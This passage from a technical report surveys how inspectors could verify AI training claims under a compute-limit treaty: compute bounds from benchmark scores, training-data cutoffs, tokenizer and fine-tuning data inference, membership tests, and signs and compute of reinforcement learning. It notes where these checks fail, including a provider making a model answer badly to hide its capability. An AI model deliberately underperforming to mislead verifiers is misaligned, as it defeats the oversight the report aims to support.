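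### What a score can support

Benchmark scores can help rank models by training compute when the models share a recipe. Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B scored 25%, 45% and 51% on GPQA Diamond, the same order as their compute. This ranking is unreliable across developers, even before post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less, though scores followed compute much more consistently among the best post-trained versions.

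Benchmark scores can also help identify models that may exceed a compute threshold. Epoch searched leaderboards for language models that matched or beat the weakest model known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, then tried to estimate the compute of each. It used training details where the developer had published enough and benchmark scores otherwise. Around mid-2025, this search and a review of major developers' releases produced a list of 33 models probably above the threshold and 22 more that Epoch couldn't rule out. The first list includes some reasoning models without compute estimates. Epoch included o1 and o3 because OpenAI had the hardware and had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

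A low benchmark score doesn't rule out high training compute, because a developer can use compute inefficiently. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, below Llama 3 70B's 38%, although Epoch thinks GPT-4 was trained with more than twice the compute. An API provider could also instruct a model to answer badly.

A high score can give a lower bound, provided that the verifier states how efficient the developer could have been:

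actual compute ≥ effective compute ÷ best available efficiency.

Suppose a model has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, measured against the Llama 3 recipe. If no developer could be more than 6 times as efficient as Meta was, training took at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. If the limit is 20 times, the lower bound falls to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The verifier also has to allow for error in the estimate of effective compute.

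Zhang and colleagues offer a way to base the assumption on data. They fitted a curve to the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems. A model that scores 65% on MMLU-Pro either used more than 10^24 FLOP in pretraining or is more efficient than almost every open model in the data.

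The curve for MMLU-Pro has held up fairly well. When the researchers fitted it to one period and tested it on the next, the share of models above the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. The curve also stayed above the best scores in a separate set of 2,400 models released up to March 2026. But newer models kept exceeding the MATH curve.

The bound is still statistical, set so that about 20 of every 1,000 models trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP would score above it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new kind of recipe could raise the true limit without appearing in their data, and a secretive developer with its own methods is a likely source of one. Training on a benchmark's questions would also raise a model's score. The researchers checked for this on a 2025 mathematics competition and found a small rise in scores that could easily be chance, so they could not rule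 it out.

A lower bound on compute can fail badly when its assumption about efficiency is wrong, as happens with GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 roughly six months after GPT-4.5. Efficiency would have improved about 8x in that time at 60x a year, the fastest of the estimates above. A verifier who allowed for this would divide 28 by 8 and conclude that GPT-5 took at least 3.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, but Epoch believes it took less than GPT-4.5. Any rule based on capability would therefore need a separate calibration for reasoning models, and developers have published too little about post-training compute for anyone to build one.

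## When the training data end and what they contained

MIRI's draft treaty caps any further training of a model that predates the agreement. An inspector enforcing that rule would need to know whether a developer had kept training an old model after the treaty took effect. If the model can recall events from after that date, that is evidence of further training, because a model can't learn about events before they happen. The tokenizer and the weights also contain some evidence of the kinds of text the developer used.

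### Three dates

"Cutoff" can mean at least three different dates. The stated cutoff is the one the developer publishes. The effective cutoff, a term from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), is specific to a source, such as Wikipedia. It is the date of the version of that source that best matches what the model learned, so one model can have many effective cutoffs. Post-training ends later than either date, and the developer's examples at that stage can add newer facts.

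Developers don't all mean the same thing by a stated cutoff. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, Anthropic distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff.

Asking the model is no better, because post-training largely determines the answer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues asked OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, for the current year in ten ways. Before fine-tuning, its answers varied widely. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers fine-tuned copies on the same examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount,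 the copies gave the shifted year, even when it was 2223. The year a model gives is therefore evidence about its fine-tuning examples, but little evidence about its pretraining data.

### Perplexity on dated documents

Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs with a four-step method based on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

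1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collect the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the readings and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

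Comparing versions of the same article removes most of the difference in difficulty between articles. Results were consistent with as few as 100 articles, but not with 50. A verifier needs the weights or an API that returns the probability of each token in a supplied text.

The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, whose Wikipedia copy dates from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for exactly that month. The method worked much less well on RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. That model's perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

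Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to old text in the training data. RedPajama's developers also used several snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 snapshot contains many pages copied from Wikipedia years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the corpus came from versions older than 2023. Developers' deduplication filters often miss versions of an article that differ by a few edits, and sometimes miss exact copies. The Pile's creators had included their Wikipedia copy three times, which made March 2020 stand out. In models trained on a deduplicated Pile, the lowest point moved earlier and became less sharp.

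The error has grown as developers have used more web data. Van Adrichem and colleagues compiled perplexity results for 13 base models (models before post-training) and found an average error of 2.71 years. They proposed a test based on verb tense instead. After "In 1960 there", a model gives a high probability to "was". With a future year, "will" or "is" becomes more probable. The test checks each year from 1950 to 2050 and reports the first for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. Its average error on the same models was 0.85 years.

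| Model | End of pretraining data | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Tense probably works better than perplexity because writers in every kind of text refer to the present, whereas perplexity depends on which copies of particular articles reached the corpus. The tense test gave a date that was too early for eight of the 13 models, right for four and too late for one. A version that also named the month was slightly more accurate on average but put OLMo 2 7B's cutoff in January 2029. A verifier could use the test to narrow the cutoff to a range of a year or two but not to prove a date.

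### Dated questions

A verifier with a text-only API can ask about events from different dates and see when the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered in advance, about seven a week. Another run of the language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average grade dropped.

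| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gives | Drops in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

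The last drop in a model's average grade is usually within a few months of the training cutoff its developer states, but for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it came ten months before that cutoff. That model's average grade was only 0.72 even before the drop, so it recalled little news from any period. The small model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered so few questions correctly that the algorithm found no drop.

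Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops went through separate training phases, such as an initial pretraining run followed by a smaller update. The dates make this doubtful as a general explanation. At least 11 models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. A change in the questions, or in the web data they all use, would explain the coincidence better.

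The estimated cutoff also depends on the subject of the questions. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a test from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and month-end share prices. They asked each model to choose among a few possible values and excluded numerical questions that it could answer by repeating the previous month's value. They put the cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance, about 27%, and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-5, this gave the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated date of September 2024. For Llama 3.3 70B, it gave the second quarter of 2021, more than two years earlier than the news questions did. Llama's training data probably included newer financial figures, but too rarely for the model to learn them exactly.

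Post-training can also hide what a model knows. Developers often train models to decline questions about events after some date, which would make a cutoff look earlier than it is. Qian and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the model to choose an answer. When GPT-5 claimed not to know a fact from before its measured cutoff, it still picked the right value 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts from after the cutoff. Telling it to answer as if on an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy.

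The wording of a question can also make a cutoff look too early. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests whether models know about Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. Models that knew about the reform often gave the old answer unless the question mentioned it. A verifier looking for the newest thing a model knows should therefore ask in several ways and count the best result.

### What a date can prove

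If a model can reliably answer questions about an event, its training probably ended after that event. For an open-weight model, the release date is the latest possible end of training. Neither date is certain for a model behind an API, because the provider can update the weights after release and can add recent facts through a search tool or hidden instructions without any training.

A few correct answers about a month don't show that a model's training data covered it. Pęzik and colleagues asked one model 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and 20 answers (8%) earned full marks through guesses or grading errors. At that rate, if a verifier asked 30 questions about a single month, a model that knew nothing about that month would earn three or more full marks 43% of the time, and ten or more about once in 15,000 tries. This assumes that the guesses are independent, so the questions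 should cover unrelated events.

The absence of recent knowledge is much weaker evidence, because training can continue for years on text that contains no news. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but the model's accuracy on news drops for events from almost two years earlier onward. In between, OpenAI could have trained it on mathematics, code or synthetic text without changing its results on a news test. Such a test can therefore reveal that a developer used recent text, but it can't rule out that the developer kept training an old model on other text.

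A date also does not show how much training took place. A short fine-tuning run on recent news articles could teach a model hundreds of new facts, and a verifier who found them would know only that some training had happened after those facts became public.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single bytes, merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a corpus into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The merge list records the order of the merges, so it shows which pair was most common at each step.

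*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) uses a tokenizer's merge list to infer the mixture of languages and code in the corpus it was trained on. Suppose a verifier counts how often three pairs occur in samples of English and in samples of code. The figures here are invented.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 20 | 4 |
| two spaces | 2 | 30 |
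| semicolon and line break | 1 | 22 |

Let c be the share of code in the corpus. If the first merge in the list is the two spaces, that pair must have been at least as common as "t" and "h":

2(1 − c) + 30c ≥ 20(1 − c) + 4c, so c ≥ 0.41.

If the second merge is "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as common as the semicolon and line break:

20(1 − c) + 4c ≥ 1(1 − c) + 22c, so c ≤ 0.51.

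Two merges have narrowed the share of code to between 41% and 51%. With more categories, each merge gives one such inequality for every pair that it beat:

Σ αᵢ × fᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σ αᵢ × fᵢ(other pair),

where αᵢ is the share of category i in the corpus and fᵢ is a pair's frequency in the sample of that category after all earlier merges. The shares must add up to 1. A linear programme, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, finds the shares that fit best. The verifier's samples never match the real corpus exactly, so the programme allows small violations and minimises their total.

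Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. The mean squared error of the estimated shares was at least 100 times smaller than that of random guesses. It was smallest for mixtures of languages and larger for mixtures of English sources, such as books and web pages, whose pair frequencies are more alike. They also used the method to estimate that 39% of the corpus for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the corpus for GPT-3.5's was code.

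These figures describe the text the developer used to build the tokenizer. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) describes this text as "often correlated" with the pretraining data, but the two can be very different. Developers may also reuse a tokenizer for years. The gpt-oss models, for example, use nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, so the merge list can't show how OpenAI's data changed between the two releases. *Train It and Forget It* also shows that a model can run without the merge list, so a developer could publish the vocabulary without it.

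A verifier with the weights can check whether the model trained on a particular token from the length of that token's row in the embedding matrix. Lennart Finke did this for gpt-oss in 2025. The shortest rows belonged to reserved tokens and to bytes that never occur in valid text. The non-English tokens with the longest rows included Chinese phrases advertising pornography and gambling, which had entered the vocabulary because the tokenizer's corpus contained a lot of spam.

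Finke also gave such phrases to OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, and asked what they meant. The models often failed to repeat the phrases, as models do with under-trained tokens, but some replies got the meaning partly right. Finke concluded that the phrases had appeared in the models' training text. The replies are better evidence for this than the row lengths, because long rows belong to frequent tokens in some models and rare ones in others. The replies also suggest that OpenAI's filters let some spam through, but they don't show how much.

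### Recovering fine-tuning data from two checkpoints

There is more detailed evidence about content when a developer publishes both a base model and a fine-tuned version. The difference between the two sets of weights is the sum of all the updates made in fine-tuning, and its direction depends on the fine-tuning text.

Morris and colleagues search a large public corpus for texts that would have pushed the weights in that direction. They calculate the update that each candidate text would make to the final layer of the base model. They then build a set one text at a time, each time adding the text that brings the set's combined update closest to the real change. Choosing the best individual matches instead gives poor results, because those texts tend to be nearly identical. To imitate the later steps of training, the method repeats the calculation at points on a straight line between the two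 checkpoints.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 web texts, then used the method to choose 1,000 texts and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The copy's perplexity on test data was 2.3, compared with 3.3 after training on randomly chosen texts and 2.0 after training on the real data. On a news classification task with GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was 80% with the selected texts, 66% with random ones and 88% with the real ones.

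The method finds texts that work nearly as well as the real ones, but it doesn't identify the real ones. In the Llama tests, the chosen texts scored almost exactly the same as random ones on measures of similarity to the true data. In the classification tests, they scored only slightly better than random. On the news task, for example, their vocabulary overlap with the real data was 85%, compared with 82% for random texts. For the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, picking the texts with the lowest perplexity worked about as well, at 2.63 compared with 2.61. A verifier could use the method to find out what a developer might have fine-tuned on, but it would be poor evidence that the developer had used any particular document.

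*WARP* estimates the share of each category of text in a model's fine-tuning data. It creates 15 intermediate models on a straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. At each one, it measures how strongly training on labelled sample texts from each category would push the model towards the fine-tuned weights. A small neural network, trained on fine-tuned models whose data mixtures are known, converts these measurements into shares.

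The researchers tested it on 5,000-text mixtures drawn from four datasets, each with three to ten categories such as news topics or review scores. The mean error in a category's share was 0.046 for BERT, a small Google model, and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small. A true share of 40% would typically come out at about 35% or 45% with BERT, and at 30% or 50% with GPT-2 Small. The error for GPT-2 Small was only a third lower than the 0.154 from guessing equal shares for every category, which doesn't use the model.

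Both methods need the base checkpoint as well as the finished model. *WARP* also needs labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data and, for its best results, dozens of fine-tuned models with known data mixtures. Morris and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. Their largest test used at most 640,000 tokens of distinct text, less than a twenty-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3 70B. Neither method has been shown to work on pretraining, which starts from random weights that developers rarely publish.

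### Testing for a single document

A membership inference test asks whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. A better version compares that loss with the loss of another model that wasn't trained on the text, since some texts are easy for any model to predict.

Fine-tuning data suits such a test because the base model provides a comparison and the fine-tuned model has often seen each text several times, but the results are mixed. *WARP* includes a baseline that estimates the mixture from the number of sample texts in each category that a membership test flags. Its error was 0.063 for BERT, not much worse than that of *WARP*'s own method, but 0.141 for GPT-2 Small, barely better than guessing equal shares.

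Pretraining data is much harder to identify. Duan and colleagues tried several membership tests in 2024 on the Pythia models, whose corpus is public, and found that most barely beat random guessing. Each document usually appears only once or a few times among billions in training, so its inclusion changes the model's loss on it very little compared with how much loss varies between texts. There is also no earlier checkpoint for comparison. The perplexity method for finding cutoffs avoids part of this problem by comparing versions of the same article and averaging over thousands of articles, but the result describes a whole source and can't show whether a given document was included.

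It can also be hard to define what counts as training on a source. The developers of Falcon RW, another open model, left Wikipedia's own site out of its training data. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in the data, copied from other websites, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia had a clear low point around January 2020. A test that detected Wikipedia text in the training data would have been correct, but anyone who concluded that the developers took it from Wikipedia's site would have been wrong.

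Stronger evidence seems to come from giving a model the start of a long passage and checking whether it produces the rest word for word, but this isn't proof either. In 2025 Ken Liu and colleagues trained language models, removed the training texts that the models could complete verbatim, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed many of the removed texts, partly because near-duplicates and short overlapping fragments remained in the data. The researchers also built datasets that made a model reproduce a chosen passage the datasets didn't contain.

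If a model reproduces a long and unpredictable passage, the content was almost certainly in its training data in some form, perhaps in pieces, in a near-copy or in another model's output. Such a completion can be evidence that the model learned from a published book, but it is weaker evidence that the developer used a particular file or dataset, because the same words could have come from somewhere else.

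## Signs of reinforcement learning

The tests for a single document rely on supervised training, which pushes a model towards particular text. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model no text to copy, and the model learns from its own generations instead, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A verifier checking whether a developer used RL, for instance to enforce MIRI's ceiling on post-training, has to look for other traces.

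### What each kind of training changes

Supervised training raises the probability of every token in the supplied text. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text.

RL changes the probabilities of answers the model can already give. A common algorithm, GRPO, works in four steps.

1. The developer samples a group of answers to one problem from the model, for example eight.
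2. A program scores each answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

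Many versions also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the goal as the reward divided by a constant c, minus this penalty. The best possible result under that goal is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / c).

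Suppose c is small enough that the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 100. A model that solved a problem 5% of the time would then solve it 84% of the time. A model that solved it one time in a million would reach only about one in 10,000, and real training wouldn't achieve even that, because the model would almost never produce a right answer for the program to reward.

Clay and colleagues tested this limit by training models to produce a line from a film, rewarding them only for the complete line. Qwen2-7B, which already produced the line about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. But when the reward gave partial credit for near misses, RL could teach behaviour that the model almost never produced at the start. With all-or-nothing rewards, a model should give much the same range of answers after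 RL as before, in different proportions, and its weights should need to change only modestly.

### Sparse changes to the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. It counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

| Model after training | Method | Model generates answers during training | Weights unchanged |
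|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | yes | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | GRPO | yes | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | yes | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | yes | 77.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | no | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | no | 95.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning stages | next-token prediction | no | 6% to 15% |

The wide gap between 15% and 68.5% doesn't separate RL from every other training method. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without the model generating anything during training, yet its weight changes are just as sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same after supervised fine-tuning with rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers and the developer fine-tunes it on the good ones. They conclude that the sparsity comes mainly from training on text close to what the model already produces.

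If this explanation is right, fine-tuning a model on its own best transcripts would leave the same sign as RL. Transcripts from a different RL-trained model are less like what the model being trained would write, so training on them should change most of its weights, as training on other supervised data does.

Training settings may account for part of the gap. All the models store weights in bfloat16, in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a smaller change to such a weight can disappear when the developer saves the model. Developers often use smaller steps for RL than for supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate 30 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for RL. A supervised run with small steps might look sparse for the same reason.

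This sign can also be missing after real RL. Someone who has only the pretrained base and the final model sees the combined changes from all post-training, so a supervised stage that changed 85% of the weights would hide the sparse changes from RL. LoRA would hide them too, because the product of its small extra matrices changes nearly every entry of the matrix it modifies.

### Staying within the base model's range

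In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar contrast in models' internal activity. They studied repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, where it agrees with whatever the user believes. For each fault, they found the internal units whose activity best predicted it, then the few directions along which that activity varied most. They compared these directions before and after training with an overlap score, which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular.

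Copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to show more or less of each fault. The overlap between their directions and the base model's was 0.69 to 0.80 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.92 to 0.96 after direct preference optimization (DPO). When DPO followed supervised fine-tuning, the directions stayed far from the base model's.

This is indirect evidence about RL, because the controlled runs used DPO. The DPO runs also seem to have affected behaviour less than the supervised runs did. On one of the paper's two behaviour scores, the DPO runs meant to raise and lower sycophancy finished at 0.37 and 0.34, while the supervised runs finished at 0.89 and 0.44. DPO may have preserved the internal structure partly because it changed the model less.

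Shen and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning (RL) changed the outputs of small chess models. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran GRPO, an RL algorithm, on puzzles with one correct solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it also lifted some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, and it raised the probability of wrong moves that the model already tended to play. Uniformly sharpening the pre-RL probabilities matched these changes only moderately well.

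A verifier could look for this reweighting by comparing a model's success rate on one attempt with its rate of succeeding at least once in 16. A model that solves a problem on 20% of single attempts already has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16, so RL that raises the single-attempt rate to 60% barely changes the 16-attempt rate. In the chess models, RL raised single-attempt success throughout, while success in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for all but the smallest model.

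However, supervised fine-tuning produced a similar pattern. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions alone, single-attempt success rose at every model size, while the gain in success within 16 attempts was smaller for larger models.

### Narrower and overconfident answers

RL should also harm calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose the answer to some kind of question is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Supervised learning on the right answers trains it to give A a probability of 60%, which is well calibrated. Under RL, a model that answers A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), and one that always answers A gets 0.6. RL therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

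OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and much less so afterwards. But GPT-4's post-training combined supervised examples with RL, and OpenAI didn't measure their effects separately. A model fine-tuned on transcripts in which an RL-trained model always gives the same answer to a question would learn the same overconfidence.

The variety of a model's output is also hard to interpret as a sign of RL. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p × ln(p) over the possible next tokens, which is zero when the model is certain. RL on a narrow set of problems often lowers entropy, but Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on a broad mix of prompts raised it and damaged the model's abilities. Many developers also add a term to training that keeps entropy from collapsing. A provider can make an API's answers less varied without any training by lowering the sampling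 temperature, which favours the most likely tokens.

### Phrases and odd wording

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check that" partway through a solution. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such self-checking emerged in R1-Zero, which had no supervised stage before RL. Rewarding correct answers would reinforce this habit if self-checking makes them more likely. But the habit can arise without RL. Researchers at Sea AI Lab found in 2025 that several open base models, including Qwen 2.5, already wrote such phrases. Models trained to imitate a teacher model's reasoning also pick them up.

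Strange wording is harder to get from ordinary text. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published excerpts of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in places where they made little sense. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can drift away from normal English unless drifting is penalized. Supervised training on human writing is unlikely to produce these habits, but supervised training on transcripts of such reasoning would. Nobody seems to have measured a false-positive rate for either kind of phrase. Many providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which would remove the evidence.

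### Finding which problems a developer used

Membership tests based on loss are poor at detecting whether a developer used a particular set of problems, such as a public benchmark, for RL. RL rewards any solution that reaches the right answer, so the published solution may not become more likely. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) tested this on Qwen2-7B by mixing 64 benchmark problems into a set of 640 for RL and holding out 64 others. RL changed the loss, but not in a way specific to the problems it had used. Supervised fine-tuning left a far stronger trace.

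*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Critique, a three-step method for measuring how firmly a model sticks to one line of reasoning.

1. Let the model solve the problem, always taking the most probable token, and record the entropy at each token.
2. Show the model its own answer, ask for a different approach, and record the entropies again.
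3. Compare the two lists. A high score suggests that the developer used the problem in RL.

The score is

cosine similarity of the two lists × (shorter length ÷ longer length).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of entropies with the same pattern and 0 for lists that are never both nonzero in the same position. It is 0.89 for (0, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), after a zero is added to the end of the second list. Multiplying by 3/4 gives a score of 0.67. The researchers reason that on problems from its RL training, a model tends to return to the path that earned rewards, even when asked for a different one.

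Several open models were trained with RL on data that included half of each benchmark. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a problem used in RL scores higher than one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Self-Critique | Perplexity test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.50 |

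Tao and colleagues show that RL leaves some trace of the individual problems used in training, but the trace is too weak to establish that any particular problem was used. They don't report how many problems the method catches at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores of used and unused problems followed bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.70 would catch about 6% of the used problems while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Their other measure, F1, which accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, is 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the four problem sets, compared with 0.67 for flagging every problem.

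Averaging over a whole benchmark should work better, because random errors partly cancel. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the average scores of 50 used and 50 unused problems would differ by nearly four standard errors. The verifier would need unused problems of the same kind and difficulty, but it is hard to be sure of finding these for a public benchmark.

Earlier exposure to the problems also weakens the signal. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on half of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that has leaked widely into pretraining data. The method's AUC was 0.59 overall, but 0.88 on the tenth of questions with the least sign of earlier exposure. Tao and colleagues didn't test the method on models that learned the same problems through supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained repeatedly on one worked solution might return to it in the same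 way.

A verifier who also has the checkpoint from before RL can do somewhat better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, sample several answers to each problem from both versions and measure how much the success rate and the probabilities changed. Combining the two measurements gives an AUC of around 0.8 and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detects roughly ten times as many of the problems used in RL as older tests. The method works worst on problems the model could already solve, since RL had little to change there. It also assumes that the developer used RL, so it can't show whether RL took place.

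The table separates the signs by what a verifier needs in order to check them.

| Sign | What the verifier needs | After supervised training on RL transcripts | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weight changes | Final weights and the checkpoint from just before RL | Present if the transcripts are the model's own | No false-positive rate |
| Little internal movement | Final weights and the base checkpoint | Untested | None for RL itself |
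| Gains on one attempt but not on 16 | Outputs of the model before and after RL | Likely | No false-positive rate |
| Low entropy, poor calibration | Final model, with probabilities | Likely | No false-positive rate |
| Self-checking or odd phrases | Final model's full reasoning text | Present | No false-positive rate |
| Self-Critique | Final model, with at least the top three probabilities | Untested | AUC 0.62 to 0.74 |
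| Liu and colleagues' comparison | Both sets of weights and a way to check answers | Untested | AUC about 0.8, with some detection at 0.1% false positives |

### How much compute RL used

Even a reliable sign of RL would not show how much compute the developer used for it. Shen and colleagues count three kinds of work per active parameter for each token in a prompt and its sampled answer.

- Sampling the answer takes one forward pass, or 2 operations.
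- Running the reference model on the answer, to calculate the penalty for drifting, takes another 2.
- Updating the weights takes the usual 6.

The total is 10, or 8 if the developer uses no reference model. Sampling is therefore only a fifth or a quarter of the work when the developer trains on every answer. A developer who discards answers straight after scoring them skips the other two steps, which gives

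sampling's share = 2 / (2 + 8f),

where f is the fraction of sampled tokens that reach the update. The share passes one half when f falls below a quarter, or below a third without a reference model.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops problems for which the model's answers are all correct or all wrong, as Liu and colleagues describe. With 16 answers per problem, a problem the model solves 99% of the time is dropped in 85% of cases, and one it solves 0.1% of the time is dropped in 98%.

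Suppose a developer has a model with 100 billion active parameters and samples 16 answers to each of 5 million problems. At 10,000 tokens per answer, including the prompt, that makes 800 billion tokens. The developer drops 90% of the problems but also keeps a reference model.

| Step | Tokens | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 800 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 71% |
| Reference model | 80 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 7% |
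| Updates | 80 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 21% |
| Total | | 2.24 × 10^23 | |

The standard formula applied to the training tokens would count only the compute for the updates, which is about half of MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The whole run uses more than twice the ceiling. If a model did the scoring instead of a simple program, its compute would add to that total.

Sampling and the reference model's pass leave no direct trace because they only read the weights. Their results affect the model only through the answers that reach an update. As with discarded synthetic data, a developer who started with only the 500,000 useful problems could reach identical weights with a tenth of the sampling. Updates can also cancel out, as Mukherjee and colleagues found for about 8% of the weights in one RL run. The share of unchanged weights does not seem to track the length of training either,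 since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for over 8,000 steps and still left 86% of the weights unchanged.

The improvement from RL might give a rough estimate. In the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points to single-attempt success, as long as scores were well below their ceiling:

score = score at a reference compute + B × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute).

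Shen and colleagues could predict the score at the reference compute from the model's pretraining loss, and the gain B from its size and number of pretraining tokens. A verifier who knew these values could solve for RL compute. Nobody appears to have tried this on a model of unknown history, and the error would be large. If B were 10 points, a 3-point error in the score would change the estimate by a factor of two. B also depends on the problems and the algorithm, which the developer may not disclose.

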